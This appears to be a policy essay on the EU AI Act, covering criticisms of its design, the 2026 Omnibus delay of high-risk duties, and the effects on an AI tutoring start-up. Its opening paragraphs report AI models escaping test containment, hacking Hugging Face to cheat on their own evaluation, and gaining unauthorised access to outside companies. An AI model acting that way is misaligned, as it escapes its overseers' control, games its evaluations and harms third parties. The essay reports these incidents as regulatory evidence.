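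By then the office had more urgent questions to ask about AI agents. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Soares adds that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on another escape, in May, involving the software library RubyGems.

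Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Commission then asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

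For the largest models, this is evidence against the view that Europe acted too early. The Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable rules on models. At that pace, a law begun after the Hugging Face attack would not give the AI Office any powers until late 2031, though a narrower law might be quicker. The incidents reflect less well on the rules themselves, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied to new models for nearly a year when the agents got out.

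Defenders of the Act mostly blame weak enforcement. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of its lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already inspect, restrict or recall dangerous models but needs political backing, money and expertise. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, called information requests a necessary but insufficient first step. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Uuk also describes members of Parliament who see gaps in the law, with nobody clearly liable when a company's experiment harms an outsider.

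More enforcement may not help if the Act doesn't cover testing, which is when the agents escaped. The Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The Commission, however, says that the duties of providers of advanced models run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. This gives Garicano's "bolted on" complaint some support, since legislators put rules about dangerous capabilities into a law designed for products on sale.

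Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether companies have kept the promises they made in the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, committing to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable.

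## Should the Act be delayed or rewritten, and what did the EU decide?

In October 2024, Silicon Continent published its first and most drastic remedy, Pieter Garicano's proposal that the EU scrap the Act and start again. Luis Garicano has since made narrower proposals, but all of them go further than a delay.

In July 2025 Garicano and Saa-Requejo called for removing Article 6 and Annex III, which they said "govern manufacturing and health care". That is mostly wrong for Annex III, whose eight fields are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Manufacturing is not among them, and health care is covered only in limited ways, such as software that sorts emergency patients or prices health insurance. AI in factory machines and medical devices is high-risk because of Article 6 and Annex I. Deleting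 Annex III alone would have freed the AI tutor from the high-risk rules but done very little for the industries the essay was about.

In place of these rules, they wanted regulators to review AI after the fact. But the same paragraph lists logging duties as a good candidate for removal, along with the EU's extension of strict product liability to AI. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the EU dropped both, regulators would have far fewer records of what a system did, and people it harmed would find it harder to get compensation.

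Garicano's argument had become more urgent by September 2025, when he wrote in Silicon Continent that Europe had "a window to act" because the high-risk duties would not apply until August 2026. He approvingly cited Mario Draghi's call to suspend those duties and quoted Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter, who doubted whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all. Garicano did not himself ask for a pause there, in the July essay or in the November manifesto. He treated the time before August 2026 as a chance to change the law's substance.

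In the manifesto of November 2025, Garicano and colleagues turned to EU lawmaking in general. They complain that EU law is "eternal" because review clauses rarely lead to repeal. They want sunset clauses, so that a law would lapse after a set period unless evidence showed a persistent market failure. They also want Parliament and the Council to set up their own teams of experts. Whenever an amendment by either body altered a law's purpose, key terms or costs, that body's team would have to publish a short report on the effects before the final deal. At present only the Commission has to assess costs and benefits, and only for its first draft.

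The proposal on amendments fits the AI Act well, because the Commission's 2021 estimates could not cover the chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added later. Sunset clauses are harder to apply. If a rule against biased hiring software works, there will be little harm to show when the rule comes up for renewal. It is also unclear whether the test is "demonstrated harm", as in the July essay, or market failure, as in the manifesto. An employer who is happy with a tool that discriminates may cause harm without any market failure in the usual sense.

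### Why he expected no correction

Garicano argues that EU officials make laws because they have little money to spend. He imagines a director-general, the top official of a Commission department, who is responsible for housing, where the EU has few powers. The official gets a new law passed to win promotion to a department with real power, such as competition or trade. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and members of Parliament are glad to work on one. National ministers agree because the law lets them act on housing without fighting vested interests at home.

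The same people then have a reason to protect the law, because undoing it would mean admitting a mistake. Garicano offers no data on promotions or on how often the EU repeals laws, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Mazzini is an exception, since he drafted the Act and now says publicly that it was a mistake.

Garicano also overstates the Commission's power when he says it could suspend large parts of the Act by reclassifying uses as no longer high-risk. Under Article 7, the Commission can take a use off the Annex III list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. High compliance costs are not a ground for removal. Even if the Commission agreed with everything Garicano says about AI tutors, it would probably still need a new law.

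Garicano also worries about staffing the more than 50 national authorities. Each market surveillance authority needs people with an "in-depth understanding" of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety, and he doubts that small countries and regions can find them. In a footnote, he passes on a lawyer friend's suggestion that some governments might stay friendly to AI by keeping their authorities weak.

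Events have supported him on readiness. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. Six months after that deadline, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE reported in *AI omnibus* (2026) that several countries were still setting theirs up. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for delay.

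### The campaign to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the Act's high-risk duties and on its rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. The Commission refused the next day and again in September, and the model rules started on time.

In a speech on 16 September, Draghi asked for less. He wanted to suspend only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand its drawbacks", and to judge AI by its real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. However, people learn little about a rule's drawbacks while it is suspended. Draghi was harder to ignore than a group of chief executives because he had written the report on which the Commission based much of its economic programme. In October, Denmark, which was then chairing the Council, also supported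 a delay.

On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. It blamed slow implementation by member states and said companies needed time to adapt, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

Both reasons stemmed from a shortage of technical standards. The Act requires providers to manage risks and use suitable data, but it leaves the detail to standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Authorities presume that a company that follows an official standard complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's research service records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. A start-up that had to comply in August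 2026 would have had to guess what the law required, even if it paid a consultant.

This is a strong argument for delay, and it does not depend on Garicano's view of the Act. Someone who thinks every duty in the Act is justified could still want companies to see the standards before they have to comply.

### What legislators adopted in 2026

The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and reached a deal in early May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

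The duties for uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

Legislators also made some substantive changes. The largest is for machinery, which now falls under its own safety law instead of directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, so manufacturers will follow one set of rules, though probably not much lighter ones. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and can then remove the overlapping duties. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient does not become high-risk. Companies no longer have to ensure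 that their staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it.

The law became stricter in other places. It now bans "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such pictures and its provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that have a listed use but qualify for an exemption. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form.

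They left the Annex III list alone. The basic requirements for high-risk systems, the earlier bans and the duties on general-purpose models also survived.

### What changed for the AI tutor

Suppose a start-up sells schools an AI tutor that counts as high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned. The amendments affect the start-up as follows.

| | Act as adopted in 2024 | After July 2026 |
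|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Use listed in Annex III | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management | Only firms with fewer than 10 staff | Firms with fewer than 250 staff |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Also firms with up to about 750 staff |
| Lower ceiling on fines | Small and medium-sized firms | Also firms with up to about 750 staff |
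| Inferring pupils' emotions from biometric data | Banned | Banned |

A founder with two colleagues gains little except time, because the 2024 Act already gave the smallest firms the other concessions. The relief mainly helps companies that have begun to grow. For example, a tutoring company with 40 employees can now simplify its quality management system, which was the largest cost in the Commission's evidence. This depends on the company having no partner or linked enterprises, and on guidelines the Commission still has to write.

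The start-up might also benefit from a rule on older products. A high-risk system that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A lift could stay exempt for many years. An AI tutor will probably get a new underlying model much sooner, and its provider would have to judge whether the change was significant. Systems meant for public authorities, which may well include those sold to state schools, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

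The amending law makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise Google if it built a tutor on Gemini, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that did the same. This reduces the scattered enforcement that Garicano complains about, but mostly for the largest companies.

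### Did the delay help?

Opponents of the Omnibus, including members of Parliament and digital-rights groups, said that a delay would reward lobbying and leave people unprotected. Six days before the proposal, 127 civil society organisations called the planned package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. Their letter also covered changes to the GDPR and other laws, so the criticism was not only about the AI Act's new dates. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that the proposal was "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That description fits the AI amendments poorly, because the relief on paperwork and fines excludes large companies and the machinery change helps industrial firms.

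The point about protection is stronger. Someone rejected by a CV-sorting program in 2027 can still rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, but the Act's high-risk rules will not yet require the employer to tell applicants about the program or the provider to keep logs that could show what went wrong. Some people will go without these protections for much longer than 16 months, because products sold before December 2027 can stay exempt as long as their design stays the same.

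Critics of the Act's design had a different objection to a pause. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam who studies how law adapts to technology, argues that it does not fix a rigid law. A post from ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, makes a similar argument, that the flaws are in the Act's concepts and will remain when the pause ends. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the final law's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time.

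Industry groups sought both a delay and a rewrite. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE urged legislators to pass the postponement quickly and handle structural reform separately, with more care. It feared that a rushed package of modest amendments would lock in the Act's flaws for years. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold for general-purpose models, but legislators did not do so. Bruegel, which doubts that deregulation would do much for Europe's technology sector, found in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) that the Commission's digital proposals introduced new inconsistencies and fell "far short of transformative reform".

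By July 2026, industry found the EU's deregulation too slow and digital-rights groups thought it went too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). Unhappiness on both sides does not show that legislators found the right balance. They could have delayed the duties to allow for the late standards and still closed the gap for older products, for instance by giving every existing system a final compliance date, as they did for systems used by public authorities.

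### Testing the prediction

Garicano wrote in September 2025 that the EU's "regulatory machine has no mechanism to encourage self-correction", and that he saw no urgency about the AI Act in Brussels. He was proved wrong about the urgency within about two months, when the Commission proposed a pause it had ruled out four and a half months earlier. Legislators finished the amending law in less than eight months, compared with three years for the original Act.

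Political pressure explains that speed better than his account of career incentives does, and some of that pressure came from governments he thought too divided to demand much. In November 2024 the EU's national leaders had already called for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission has since produced ten omnibus packages. An ambitious official can now make a career by simplifying laws, at least while the leaders want laws simplified.

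He was more accurate about what the correction would look like. In the same post, he described the Commission's earlier omnibus bills as measures that cut reporting, raise thresholds and extend deadlines without reopening the substance of the laws. That description also fits the changes to the AI Act, except for those on machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component. In its official reasoning, the EU did not admit any error in the Act's design either. It wrote in the amending law that the burden was "heavier than expected" because standards and authorities were late, and it promised not to reduce protection. The simplification also added several new articles, a new annex and a new ban.

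The Act also requires the Commission to review the bans and the Annex III list every year. So far legislators have added to the bans and removed nothing from Annex III, which roughly matches what Garicano and his co-authors say about review clauses. But the list may instead have survived because many legislators believe that software used to mark exams or choose job applicants needs strict rules. Garicano's theory treats their refusal to remove those rules as a failure to correct a mistake, but they would say the rules were never a mistake. The outcome of the Omnibus cannot show which of them is right.

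Garicano does not appear to have commented publicly on the Omnibus. His second essay with Saa-Requejo, from 2026, does not mention it. However, the essay's plan for hospitals and schools to buy AI tools would create customers for some systems the postponed rules cover.
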